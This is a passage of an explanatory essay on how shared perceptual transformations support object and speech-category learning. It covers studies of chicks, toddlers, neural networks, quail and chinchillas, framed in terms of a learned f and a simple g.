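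People relearn in similar ways. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* describes an experiment in which participants looked towards artificial objects that changed identity before their eyes arrived. The review distinguishes such work on particular objects from studies in which people learn a more general relation between how things look at the edge of vision and at its centre, so relearning may sometimes extend beyond particular objects. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, built a model from the changes in monkeys' cells and used it to predict how people's recognition would change after false sequences. The predictions largely matched the size, direction and speed of the changes.

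### Networks that see what chicks and toddlers see

Learning by linking successive views could explain how chicks do so well with one object. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* tests this idea. The researchers recreated the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained networks on those images. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. Those that learned by linking successive images also tended to succeed and fail at the same viewpoints as the chicks.

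This weakens the argument that evolution must have supplied most of *f*. Some of the networks were transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about how images are laid out than convolutional networks. The result shows that a general learning rule and a chick's visual experience can be enough, but not that chicks learn this way. It also shares the main limitation of the chick experiments, since a single object provides no test of transfer between categories.

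*Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* describes networks that learned by linking successive images from recordings of what toddlers saw. Some learned from the area around the toddler's gaze, and others from areas chosen with random eye movements or with no eye movements. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to recognise objects from each network's output, which is Baxter's arrangement of a learned *f* and a simple *g*. Recognition was best with the toddlers' real eye movements, and adults' gave a similar result.

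As with the Korean letters, eye movements seem to do some of the centring, so successive images differ mainly in how the object appears. Researchers could also use the method to test sharing directly, by training *f* on the toddlers' views of some objects and then testing how many views *g* needs of a different object.

### Consonants learned by quail and chinchillas

Animals have also learned categories of human speech. Kluender, Diehl and Killeen (1987), in *Japanese quail can learn phonetic categories*, trained quail to distinguish syllables beginning with "d" from syllables beginning with "b" or "g". In training, each consonant came before four vowels. The birds then correctly classified the same consonants before eight new vowels.

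Kluender and colleagues found no single acoustic feature or pattern that could explain the birds' success. They suggest that the quail learned a more complicated relation between sounds and categories. In Baxter's terms, the hearing of a bird without language already provides an *f* from which a learner can get a *g* that works across vowels. Patricia Kuhl and James Miller had shown something similar with chinchillas in 1975. The chinchillas learned to tell "t" from "d" in syllables spoken by four people, then correctly classified new examples, including artificial ones.

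These experiments count against the view that only people have the decoder that Liberman thought speech requires. They are weaker evidence about shared transformations, because the quail were tested on new vowels with consonants they already knew. They had heard "d", "b" and "g" before several vowels each, and may have learned separately how each consonant varies. A researcher could test whether that knowledge carries over to a new consonant by teaching it to the birds before a single vowel and checking whether they recognise it before the others.
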